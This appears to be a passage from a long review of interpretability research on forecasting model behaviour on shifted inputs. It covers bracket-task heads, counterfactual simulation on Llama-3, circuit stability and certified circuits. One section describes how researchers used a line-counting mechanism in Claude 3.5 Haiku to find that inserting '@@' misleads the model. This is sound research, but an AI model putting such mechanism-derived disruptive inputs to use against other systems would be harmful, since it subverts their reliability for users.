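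The attention statistics did slightly better than the hierarchical heads. They include the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, and none of them is based on nesting.

Li and colleagues also studied 79 larger, six-layer transformers that turn English statements into questions. For example, a model should turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It can learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. These are the same word in every familiar sentence, but they differ in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the main-clause rule gives a grammatical question.

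This time the researchers looked in the first three layers for heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary, and found at least one in 59 of the 79 models. Of these models, 76 per cent mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and they made up 85 per cent of all the models that did. These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models, or 67 per cent, mostly followed the rule. Using the heads to predict which models will follow it is therefore only modestly better than guessing that every model will.

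It is also unclear what the heads detect. The main clause's auxiliary always comes first in familiar sentences, so a head that finds the first auxiliary would look the same as one that finds the main clause's auxiliary. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a similar ambiguity in machine translation, where a model might use gender directly or use a person's profession as a proxy for it. Both interpretations can be reproducible, and we can only tell which one to act on by testing their different predictions on new data.

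### What happens when researchers remove the heads

The bracket models have two main types of hierarchical head. A violation-detecting head attends to positions with negative depth. A sign-matching head attends to those positions only if the string also ends at a negative depth. Otherwise, it attends to the other positions. Most models with a hierarchical head had only the sign-matching type.

All the new strings end at depth zero, so a sign-matching head should attend to the positions without negative depth. But 25 per cent of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings became violation detectors on the new ones. The familiar data may not have determined what these heads would do, because familiar strings with a negative depth somewhere never end at zero.

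To test whether the models relied on such attention patterns, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This made models follow nesting less often if they had heads that detected violations on the new strings, and more often if they had heads that were sign-matching on those strings. Both types of head are more common in models that follow nesting, even though the sign-matching heads hinder it. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern, but with weaker effects.

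This reversal occurred only when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on new strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as a real forecast requires, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. The switch from sign-matching to violation-detecting may partly explain the difference. In the question-forming models, ablating the heads changed the results on new sentences by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues present the reversal as proof that a head's behaviour can predict a model's rule without causing it, not as a general result.

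Replacing the bracket models' attention patterns with equal attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but had large effects on new strings. The correlation between the two effects across models was only 0.24, so this ablation on familiar strings would have been a poor guide to how much a model depended on its attention patterns on new ones.

### Backup components

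One possible reason, suggested by Li and colleagues, is that the models contain backup components that compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. They don't identify any such components. In this task, the backup might just be counting. A head that attends equally to every token can still measure the proportions of opening and closing brackets, which is enough to label all the familiar strings but not to detect improper nesting in the new ones, where the counts are always equal. This is only a guess, since earlier work has shown that a transformer with uniform attention can in principle check nesting too.

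The evidence for backups is better in language models. *Copy Suppression* (2023) distinguishes two ways other heads compensate when researchers remove the name movers from the indirect object circuit. Backup heads, which contribute little in a normal run, attend more to the right name and copy it. Negative heads attend less to the right name, so they lower its score less than before.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked for the same effect in ordinary text, using a million tokens from Pythia-1B's training data. Other components partly made up for the loss of many heads in the later layers. This supports Li and colleagues' suggestion that models compensate for damage on familiar inputs. They also suggest that the compensation fails on new inputs, which these results don't show.

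If ablating a component changes nothing on familiar inputs, the component may have a backup, or it may just be idle on those inputs. Its normal output helps tell these cases apart, because an idle component contributes almost nothing, while one with a backup may contribute a lot. But ablations on familiar inputs can't show whether the backup would also work on new ones.

### Forecasting without explaining

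An attention pattern could forecast a rule without causing it, just as a falling barometer forecasts a storm. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, an early workshop version of the bracket study, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) used the forecasts to challenge the view that only causal interventions can explain a model's behaviour. In the later paper, Li and colleagues argue that an interpretation that predicts well can be worth having even if the model doesn't rely on the structure it describes.

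This is reasonable for predicting the model but risky for changing it. If someone removed the heads that were sign-matching on the new strings to stop a bracket model from following the nesting rule, they would probably strengthen the rule.

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) also used correlations to forecast how well image classifiers would perform on new data. They measured the geometry of a network's internal representations of each type of object in familiar images. Reductions in two of the measures predicted weaker performance on new data more reliably than accuracy on the familiar images did.

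Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, used circuits for a similar purpose. They trained 48 image classifiers on three of four visual styles (photos, art, cartoons and sketches) and ranked them by their likely accuracy on the fourth. For each classifier, they found a circuit for every class of object in every training style, then calculated

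score = average similarity of same-class circuits across styles − average similarity of different-class circuits across styles

A classifier scores high if it uses similar circuits for, say, dogs in photos and dogs in cartoons, but different circuits for dogs and horses. The ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on the fourth style, compared with 0.73 for a ranking by accuracy on the training styles.

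The method needs several training styles, as the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52 with only one. There was also only one model for each of the 48 combinations of architecture, training method and regularisation, so the score may partly reflect which training choices work best. The bracket study could separate these influences because it included many models with the same settings.

### Why large models are harder to forecast

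Li and colleagues designed the bracket task around two rules, but some models still behaved in a way the team hadn't planned for. Researchers rarely have a complete list of the rules a large language model might be following, so they may not know which attention patterns to look for. Li and colleagues add that interpretable structure is harder to find outside synthetic tasks, and that single heads and random variation matter less in larger models.

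The forecasts also depended on having many models to compare, because researchers learned how well hierarchical heads predict nesting by testing all of the models on the new strings. A developer with one large model can't measure such a relationship, and if she already has the new inputs, she can run the model on them. The method is more useful to someone who has tested many similar models and wants to screen another before using it on the same kind of new input.

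Hidden differences can also arise outside toy tasks. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) describes 100 versions of BERT, a language model from Google, that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All started from the same pretrained model but differed in the random initialisation for fine-tuning. They performed about equally well on familiar sentence pairs but very differently on pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. When researchers have only one pretrained model to study, they can instead compare inputs and look for internal signals that separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

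## Can a known mechanism forecast a language model's errors on shifted inputs?

Researchers can forecast a model's errors at run time or in advance. A run-time forecast uses the model's activations on the new input, so researchers can't make it until they have that input, but it may still catch a doubtful answer before anyone relies on it. An advance forecast uses only what researchers have learned from familiar inputs, and it is the only kind that can warn a developer about inputs nobody has tried yet.

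In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used existing explanations of how language models solve five tasks to forecast whether Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They located the relevant variables in the model, then checked whether its internals still fitted the explanation as the model processed each new prompt. They forecast a correct answer if the fit was good and an error if it was poor.

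### Finding a variable inside the model

Each explanation is a high-level causal model, a small diagram in which the inputs determine an intermediate variable and that variable determines the answer. For IOI, the intermediate variable is the position of the name that isn't repeated, either first or second, and the answer is the name at that position. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, where the S-inhibition heads work mainly through position.

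The researchers then searched for the part of the network that holds each variable, using a method called distributed alignment search. It doesn't select heads and connections, as a circuit search does. It looks for a subspace, which is a set of directions in the residual stream at a particular layer and token. To test a subspace, the researchers use activation patching, but swap only part of a source prompt's residual stream into the run on a base prompt:

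r_new = (I − P) · r_base + P · r_source

Here P picks out the part of a vector that lies in the subspace, and I − P keeps the rest. If the subspace holds the variable, the model should answer the base prompt as though the variable had its value from the source prompt. Suppose the unrepeated name comes first in the base prompt and second in the source prompt. After the swap, the model should output the base prompt's second name, even though it's the repeated one.

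Training adjusts the directions so that more swaps give the answer the causal model predicts. The share of swaps that do so is the interchange intervention accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs of familiar prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. The five tasks and the changes they made to the prompts were:

| Task | What the model has to do | Internal variable | Changes to the prompts |
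|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Give the name that isn't repeated | Position of that name | Chinese names; a reworded question |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two limits | Results of the two comparisons | New currency sign; typos |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | The country | Japanese text; worked examples from one country |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Position of the chosen option | New option labels; a distracting fifth option |
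| UnlearnHP | Name the book a passage comes from, but hide all knowledge of Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; a reworded question |

### Two ways to score an answer

The first method, counterfactual simulation, takes the contents of the subspace on the new prompt and inserts them into k familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. For each of these, the causal model predicts what the answer should now be. The score is the share of predictions that come true:

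score = (1/k) · Σ_i [answer after swap i = predicted answer]

where the bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Another version uses the probabilities of the first few output tokens, so it needs no rule for extracting an answer from the text.

If a task has two variables, the researchers check each separately. In PriceTag, they noticed that the model may take a shortcut. If the price is below the lower limit, the model seems to answer "no" without using the result of the upper-limit check.

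Value probing is cheaper, because it doesn't need k extra runs of the model. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value from the subspace. On a new prompt, the classifier gives each possible value v a probability p(v), and the score is the highest of these:

score = max_v p(v)

The score is low when the new prompt's representation lies between those of two values, or outside the region that familiar prompts occupy.

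A poster by Huang and colleagues gives an example from algebra, a multiple-choice question that asks for the degree of a field extension and offers the options 0, 4, 2 and 6. When the options are labelled A to D, the model correctly answers B. When they are labelled "Alpha", "Bravo", "Charlie" and "Delta", it wrongly answers "Delta".

1. The causal model states that the network settles on the position of an option and then outputs the label at that position.
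2. The researchers locate the position variable using familiar questions. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they found it in layer 17 at the last token of the prompt.
3. They run the relabelled question and save the contents of the subspace. The model answered "Delta", so the subspace should hold "fourth".
4. They insert these contents into familiar questions with the labels A to D. If the subspace does hold "fourth", the model should now answer D every time.
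5. They count how often it does. If it answered D on only 3 of 10 questions (an invented figure), the score would be 0.3, which suggests an error.

In value probing, the classifier would read the subspace directly. If it gave "second" a probability of 0.45 and "fourth" 0.40 (also invented numbers), the score would be only 0.45.

Neither score measures whether the algebra is right. If the model had got the degree wrong and strongly favoured the fourth option, both scores would be high and the forecast would be wrong. The method can detect failures in how the model chooses an option, but not failures to work out the right answer.

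### How well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones

Huang and colleagues measured success with AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve shows, for every possible cut-off, what share of right answers and what share of wrong answers score above it. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

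AUC-ROC = Pr(s_right > s_wrong) + ½ · Pr(s_right = s_wrong)

For example, if two right answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The researchers compared their methods with two older ones, confidence scores and correctness probes. A confidence score is the average log probability of the tokens in the model's answer. They tried four versions of this score, which differed in the choice of tokens and the temperature (a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities). For the correctness probes, they trained linear classifiers on familiar prompts to tell right answers from wrong ones, usually from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt.

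The older methods did well on familiar prompts. On PriceTag, the last-token probe scored 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. On MMLU, the best confidence-based method scored 0.810, compared with 0.785 for counterfactual simulation. Counterfactual simulation was clearly better on IOI, where it scored 0.999 and confidence scored 0.935.

Its advantage was larger on changed prompts. The table shows seven of the ten changes. The confidence column gives the best of the four versions for each change. This favours confidence, because the best version varied and a forecaster wouldn't know which to choose.

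| Change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag: currency sign | 96 → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| IOI: Chinese names | 98 → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL: Japanese text | 90 → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL: examples from Suriname | 90 → 72% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
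| MMLU: distracting option | 65 → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP: longer passages | 97 → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP: reworded question | 97 → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

(The paper's main results list 78 per cent accuracy for the RAVEL examples, but the scores match those it reports separately for Suriname, where accuracy was 72 per cent.)

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over the older methods. Value probing was much less consistent. It scored 0.870 on PriceTag prompts with typos and 0.805 on reworded IOI prompts, but little better than chance on Chinese names. With new option labels, as in the algebra example, it scored 0.777, about the same as the last-token probe (0.784) and confidence (0.761).

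On IOI, the last-token probe's score fell from 0.822 on familiar prompts to 0.444 on reworded ones, which is worse than guessing. The probe had apparently learned something that correlated with right answers on the familiar prompts but had little to do with how the model produced those answers.

In a further experiment with RAVEL, the advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence grew as the model's accuracy fell. The researchers put two worked examples from one country before each question and varied the country. With Vietnam, the model was right 89 per cent of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation scored 0.933 and 0.932. With Suriname, the score for confidence fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.931.

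A strong causal effect doesn't always make a variable a good predictor of errors. AUC-ROC generally rose with interchange intervention accuracy, but some early-layer representations passed the swap test and still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early values easily whether or not it answers correctly. A forecaster therefore needs to find the step where the model tends to fail, as well as the steps that affect its answer.

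### How useful the scores would be in practice

The best scores come from IOI, where a forecast is least necessary because anyone can find the unrepeated name in the prompt and compare it with the model's answer. The description of the method even allows the expected position to come from the prompt itself, in which case the forecaster already knows the right answer. A forecast would be more useful on MMLU, where the right answer is hard to find, but there counterfactual simulation beat confidence by only 0.04 with the distracting option and did worse than confidence on familiar questions. RAVEL is more encouraging, since a user who asks which country a city is in may not know the answer.

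AUC-ROC also doesn't account for how rare errors are. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but the model was wrong only 4 per cent of the time on the longer Harry Potter passages. Suppose a score flags 80 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones. In a balanced test, 80 per cent of the flagged answers are wrong. Among 1,000 answers with 40 errors, the score flags 32 wrong answers and 192 right ones, so only about 14 per cent of the flagged answers are wrong.

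The researchers also excluded answers that they couldn't classify as right or wrong, such as an IOI answer that wasn't a name. These made up less than 10 per cent of outputs for the prompts they kept. Excluding them is reasonable when studying one mechanism, but a user would want warnings about those failures too.

### Do consistent circuits mean reliable answers?

Whereas counterfactual simulation examines one answer at a time, Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares circuits across different parts of a task. Sun reasons that a model should cope with longer numbers if it uses one procedure to add numbers of any length, but must eventually fail if it uses a separate procedure for each length, because its capacity is limited.

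Sun doesn't decide which connections belong in a circuit. Each connection e keeps a number for its importance on a subtask s, and together these numbers form a "soft circuit":

c_s(e) = average of [L(model with e ablated) − L(model)] over the prompts in s

where L is a score of the model's output. Stability is then the average similarity between the soft circuits of two randomly chosen subtasks:

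stability = average of ρ(c_s, c_s′)

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the connections rank in the same order on both subtasks and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Researchers can divide a task into subtasks in several ways, and the formal definition uses the division with the lowest stability. A model is stable if that value exceeds a chosen threshold.

The first test was addition in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Each number had one to eight digits, which gave 64 combinations of lengths. Sun linked combinations whose soft circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6, and they formed about five groups. Additions with the longer number first fell into a different group from those with the longer number second, although order doesn't affect the sum. The model also tended to be more accurate with the longer number first, in some cases by more than 20 per cent.

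Accuracy also dropped sharply between some neighbouring combinations in different groups, such as adding two six-digit numbers and adding a six-digit number to a seven-digit one, but it fell more smoothly within a group. For two of the groups, Sun fitted an exponential curve that accounts for nearly all the variation (R² above 0.99). However, the curve has three adjustable parameters, and Sun fitted it to at most eight accuracies per group, all of which were already known.

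The grouping depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 combinations form a single group, and about 80 per cent of the possible groups appear between 0.58 and 0.79. Sun's threshold of 0.6 falls within that range, so a small adjustment can change the groups, although a separate visualisation without a threshold gave similar clusters.

In the second test, Microsoft's small model phi-1.5 evaluated Boolean expressions such as "not (True)". Sun compared the circuits for expressions with and without brackets.

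| Operators | Can brackets change the answer? | Circuits with and without brackets | Effect of adding brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | No | Different | Performance fell by 40 per cent |
| not, and | Yes | Different | Performance was more stable |
| not, and, or | Yes | Different | Performance was more stable |

Brackets can matter in the last two rows because "not (False and False)" is True while "not False and False" is False. Sun argues that a model should use different circuits when brackets can change the answer and the same circuit when they can't. The model broke this rule only with "not", which is also where its performance suffered.

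The comparison gave the same result in every row, so Sun couldn't have used it alone to identify the case in which performance would fall. Sun also needed to know what brackets do in logic. When researchers understand a task less well, they may not know whether different circuits are a good sign or a bad one.

A third test asked models to judge whether statements about sport are plausible. This task has no obvious subtasks, so Sun divided the questions at random, and acknowledges that this measures how much the circuits vary between samples rather than between real subtasks. Prompting two larger models to reason step by step raised both accuracy and circuit stability. However, written reasoning also makes the outputs longer, so the circuit scores average over more tokens, which could make them steadier whether or not the model reuses its components.

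Sun shows that differences in circuits sometimes accompany differences in accuracy. The paper doesn't report a correlation between the two across all 64 kinds of addition, which would be the obvious test of whether one predicts the other. Sun also accepts that two different circuits can carry out the same algorithm, and the copying experiments in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggest that this does happen. A low stability score may therefore not mean that the model will make more errors.

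### Ranking and monitoring image models

*Inside-Out* (2026) uses circuits to estimate how well vision transformers, which process image patches much as language models process tokens, will perform on new kinds of images. It proposes one measure, Dependency Depth Bias, to help developers choose between models before deployment, and another, the Circuit Shift Score, to track a deployed model and show when its performance has probably fallen.

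Tests of the first measure varied the visual style of pictures, the hospital that supplied medical images, and the location of wildlife cameras. According to the conference abstract, the two measures correlated with real performance better than existing measures, by an average of 11.0 per cent for Dependency Depth Bias and 45.3 per cent for the Circuit Shift Score. These figures are relative to existing measures, so they don't show how accurate the estimates were.

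Neither measure needs labels for the new images, which is useful in medicine, where labelling takes experts' time. But both need the images themselves, so a developer who had none from the new hospital couldn't calculate the score. "Before deployment" here means before the chosen model goes into use. Banerjee and colleagues avoided the need for new images by comparing a classifier's circuits across several training styles.

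### An input that the mechanism suggested

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used a mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to find an input that would mislead the model. They studied how it breaks lines in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to compute how many characters are in each line.

1. Attention heads in the first layers combine the lengths of the tokens since the last line break into an estimate of the number of characters in the current line.
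2. Other heads compare this estimate with the width of earlier lines. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line, and together they give a good estimate of the space left.
3. Later in the network, the model combines this with the length of the word it is about to write. If the word won't fit, the model predicts a line break.

The character count lies mostly in a six-dimensional subspace. When the researchers replaced the contents of that subspace with those for another count, they changed whether the model broke the line, which confirmed that the model uses the count.

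The researchers then ran the counting heads on a wider range of text. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to "@@", which marks the start of a changed section in files that compare two versions of a program. In such a file, it may make sense to start counting from "@@". The researchers predicted that the same characters would disrupt the count in ordinary prose.

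To test this, the researchers put "@@" into a passage about aluminium without changing the length of the line. The model had given a probability of 0.79 to the line break that should end the original passage. The insertion disrupted this prediction, and the heads did attend to "@@". Inserting "@@" also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

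The paper doesn't report how often "@@" works across different passages, but it does compare "@@" with other insertions in the aluminium passage. Of 180 two-character sequences, most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. Only "a few" substantially disrupted that prediction, mostly sequences that occur in code or separate parts of a text, such as ">>". If "a few" means about five, a sequence chosen at random had roughly a 3 per cent chance of working, so the success of "@@" was probably not luck.

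The researchers didn't use the mechanism to predict which other sequences would be disruptive. They found them by testing all 180, which required no knowledge of the heads. Studying the heads did help explain the results afterwards, because sequences that drew more of the heads' attention tended to affect the line break more.

### Which forecasts came before the new input?

In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose another way to forecast errors in advance, using an index calculated from training data alone. The index uses patching to measure how consistently a model's internals respond when one part of an input changes. They prove that a high index limits how much worse the model can do on new combinations of familiar parts.

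| Work | What it forecasts | What it needs from the new inputs | When it is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, counterfactual simulation | Whether an answer is right | Activations and the model's answer | Run time |
| Huang and colleagues, value probing | Whether an answer is right | Activations | Run time |
| De Varda and colleagues | Which arithmetic problems in words the model will solve | Activations | Run time |
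| Sun | Differences in accuracy between subtasks | A set of prompts for each subtask | Once examples exist |
| *Inside-Out* | Which model will do best, or when one model will do worse | A set of unlabelled images | Once examples exist |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Which classifier will do best on a new style | Nothing | In advance |
| Li and colleagues | Which rule a model will follow | Nothing, but other models' results on such inputs | In advance |
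| Bukkapatnam and Karuturi | A limit on the loss of performance | Nothing | In advance |
| Wang and colleagues, repeated "Mary" | A kind of prompt with more errors | Nothing | In advance |
| Gurnee and colleagues | An insertion that disrupts line breaking | Nothing | In advance |

The forecasts about individual answers all need the model's activations on the new input. The forecasts made before running the model mostly concern averages, rankings or broad types of input. Gurnee and colleagues came closest to an advance forecast for a particular prompt, but they only had to find one prompt that would fail. That is much easier than predicting whether any given prompt will fail, which requires the mechanism to cover every way the model can go wrong.

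Run-time forecasts may still be early enough for some purposes. Value probing can read the variable before the model writes anything, so a system could withhold the answer or pass the question to a person. Counterfactual simulation is slower, since the model must answer first and each of the k swaps needs a further run. Huang and colleagues didn't apply it to a model with 70 billion parameters because of the compute it would need.

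### Right answers and choices of action

A forecaster can often tell whether an answer is right by checking whether the usual mechanism has failed. Predicting what the model will do instead is harder. Even if a developer had known in advance that new option labels would disrupt the algebra question, she wouldn't have known whether the model would choose the first, third or fourth option until she ran it.

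Of the five tasks, UnlearnHP is the closest to a choice of action, because its internal variable is whether to refuse. It was also among the tasks where counterfactual simulation did worst on shifted inputs, with scores of 0.860 and 0.772. The instructions still specified whether the model should refuse. If they had left that decision to the model, the researchers could still have tested whether its refusal variable matched its behaviour, but they would have had no right or wrong answers to check their forecasts against.

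Counterfactual simulation also assumes that a model will be right if it works in the familiar way. This is reasonable when researchers know that the familiar procedure solves the task, as they do for finding an unrepeated name. The assumption fails when the procedure worked only on familiar inputs. A bracket model that checks for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets would process new strings just as it processed the old ones, so this kind of score would not predict its errors, even if the developers had wanted the model to check nesting.

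## How far do formal guarantees about circuits reach?

Tests on sample prompts can't cover every input, so some researchers try to prove properties of circuits instead. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that the field has no consensus on how to assess whether an account of a circuit is complete, minimal or generalisable, and suggests that statisticians could help. Three kinds of guarantee already exist, each covering a different kind of change.

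### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 independent prompts from the discovery distribution and finds that the circuit and the model choose the same name on every one. If the true rate of mismatches were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^1000, which is just under 5 per cent when p is 0.3 per cent. She can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Like the percentile bound of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, this bound holds only for prompts drawn in the same way.

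The result extends to some new distributions. Let P(x) be the probability of prompt x under the old distribution and Q(x) its probability under the new one, and let B be the set of prompts that produce a mismatch. If no prompt is more than w times as likely as before, then

Q(B) = Σ_{x in B} Q(x) ≤ Σ_{x in B} w · P(x) = w · P(B)

So the mismatch rate can grow by at most a factor of w. As an illustration, if w is 50, a rate of 0.3 per cent can rise to at most 15 per cent. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, derive the same bound for a classifier's error, assuming that the correct label for each input is the same under both distributions. Here the model's own answer replaces the correct label, so the assumption holds automatically when the model's weights are fixed.

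The bound can't be tightened without knowing where the mismatches are. If 2 per cent of the old prompts mention a kiss, all the new ones do, and nothing else changes, then w is 50. If every mismatch occurs on a prompt that mentions a kiss, an overall rate of 0.3 per cent on the old prompts means a rate of 15 per cent on the kiss prompts among them. The rate on the new prompts is then also 15 per cent, exactly 50 times the old rate.

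The bound is weaker for real circuits. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the hand-built IOI circuit under mean ablation disagreed with GPT-2 small on about 1.2 per cent of prompts. With w at 50, the bound would be 60 per cent. With w above about 83, the bound would exceed 100 per cent and rule nothing out.

The researcher also needs to know w, which depends on the new prompts as well as the old ones. Sometimes there is no finite w at all. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) gives an example with two distributions over positive numbers, whose densities are e^(−x) and x · e^(−x). Every value is possible under both, but the ratio between them is x, which has no upper limit. A weaker bound still holds if large ratios are rare under the new distribution:

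Q(B) ≤ w · P(B) + Q(prompts more than w times as likely as before)

These guarantees don't cover prompts that had zero probability in the discovery distribution. The IOI discovery distribution has 15 templates, so any prompt from a different template has zero probability. The bound doesn't apply to such a prompt even if it closely resembles an old one. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes an example in which old and new points alternate along a line, with every old point labelled 0 and every new point labelled 1. The best classifier for the old points always answers 0, so it gets every new point wrong.

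### Certifying what the search selects

The density-ratio bound applies to a fixed circuit, but a circuit search can return a different circuit after a small change to its dataset. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to guarantee that the search will return the same circuit after someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples. Their method works with any circuit search.

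1. They delete each example from the discovery dataset with probability p_del.
2. They run the search on the examples that remain and record which components it selects.
3. They repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
4. They keep a component if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, after allowing for sampling error. They leave out components that the search rejects equally often, and also those for which the vote is too close to call.

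An edited example can affect a run only if it survives the deletion. The chance that all r edited examples are deleted is p_del^r, so r edits can lower a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − p_del^r. A component that starts above τ keeps its majority as long as

τ − (1 − p_del^r) ≥ 0.5

Solving for r gives the number of edits that the certificate covers:

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del ⌋

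For image models, Anani and colleagues mostly used a τ of 0.95 and a p_del of 0.6, which covers a single edit. For language tasks, they raised p_del to as much as 0.99, which covers up to 59 edits.

Their theorem states that a certified component would still be certified after the edits, but their proof shows only that it would keep its majority. With the image settings, one new photo could lower a component's share from 0.96 to 0.56. The component would still have a majority, but a fresh run would leave it out because 0.56 is below the required 0.95. A component whose share was previously too close to decide either way could also enter the circuit. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the circuit as a whole stays the same.

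The largest radii raise another problem, because the result depends on how the method treats runs in which no prompts remain. The language datasets had 100 prompts, so when p_del is 0.99, one prompt remains on average, and in about 37 per cent of runs none does. A connection therefore can't get more than 85 per cent of the votes without getting some from these empty runs.

Even a perfect certificate of this kind would show only that the search gives a stable answer. A useless search that returned the same circuit for every dataset would pass with any number of edits. Although the replacement prompts can be anything, the certificate doesn't show that the circuit works on them.

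### Certified circuits on shifted data

Anani and colleagues therefore separately measured how well the circuits performed on new data. The image circuits come from ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, and the language circuits from GPT-2 small. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Shifted data | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos chosen because they fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
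| Objects in unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Blurred photos | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| IOI with a distracting clause | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Harder IOI with a longer distraction | 79% | 85% | 91% |
| Greater-than with a distraction | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The certified circuits were also smaller, with 80 per cent fewer connections on the shifted greater-than prompts. Anani and colleagues argue that certification removes components that respond to accidental features of the dataset. In the circuit for digital watches, for instance, the removed components mostly responded to things like hands and wrists.

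But these figures measure how often the circuit is correct, not how often it agrees with the model. On the photos that fool classifiers, the model is right 7 per cent of the time and the certified circuit 94 per cent. Both are right on at most 7 per cent of the photos and both are wrong on at most 6 per cent, so they agree on no more than 13 per cent. On the harder IOI prompts, they disagree at least 12 per cent of the time. If the full model uses wrists to recognise watches, a circuit that ignores wrists may recognise watches better but predict the model's behaviour less well.

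The researchers tested each image circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 per cent. They also reported results for the circuit size that did best on each test set, and for the language tasks the best certification settings too, which someone forecasting behaviour on new data couldn't choose in advance. The gains also depend on the architecture. In a vision transformer, the certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about 2 percentage points at their best sizes.

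The example prompts for the two IOI shifts mention the recipient a second time, as DoubleIO does. Certified circuits got most of these prompts right, so, like the original IOI circuit, they can do the task on prompts where the stated algorithm fails.

### Certifying a match over a region of inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify something closer to what a forecaster needs, which is that the circuit's output stays close to the model's. They start from a few images and consider every image that differs from one of them by at most ε at each pixel. This is an infinite set, so testing samples from it can't settle the matter. For every image z in the region, they require

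|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ

where f_C and f_G are the circuit's and the full model's logits for the right class.

To check this, they join a copy of the circuit to the full model so that both receive the same image. They then give the combined network to a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. The circuit passes if the verifier can show that the two logits never differ by more than δ in that region. The search starts with the full model and tries removing one component at a time, keeping a removal only if the smaller circuit still passes.

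For comparison, the researchers ran the same search but checked the condition only on the original images. They then used the verifier to check how many of the resulting circuits would have passed.

| Task | Components in the model | ε | Ordinary circuits that pass | Average size, ordinary and certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 0.010 | 19% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
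| Small colour photos | 72 | 0.015 | 47% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.001 | 28% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Steering on a runway | 8 | 0.005 | 10% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Every certified circuit passes by design, and most are only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. Checking a circuit on a few images can miss failures on almost identical images. The paper shows a photo of a bird altered at an ε of 0.015, the largest in the table, and it is hard to tell apart from the original.

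Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits against changes in the ablation. The image stays fixed, while the removed components can take any values they would have on images in the region. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test. This certification addresses part of the problem Miller and colleagues raised, though only for replacement values from a small region.

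A certified circuit can still predict a different class from the model, because the guarantee about outputs covers only the logit of the right class and allows a tolerance δ. This tolerance was 2 for digits and photos and 5 for traffic signs.

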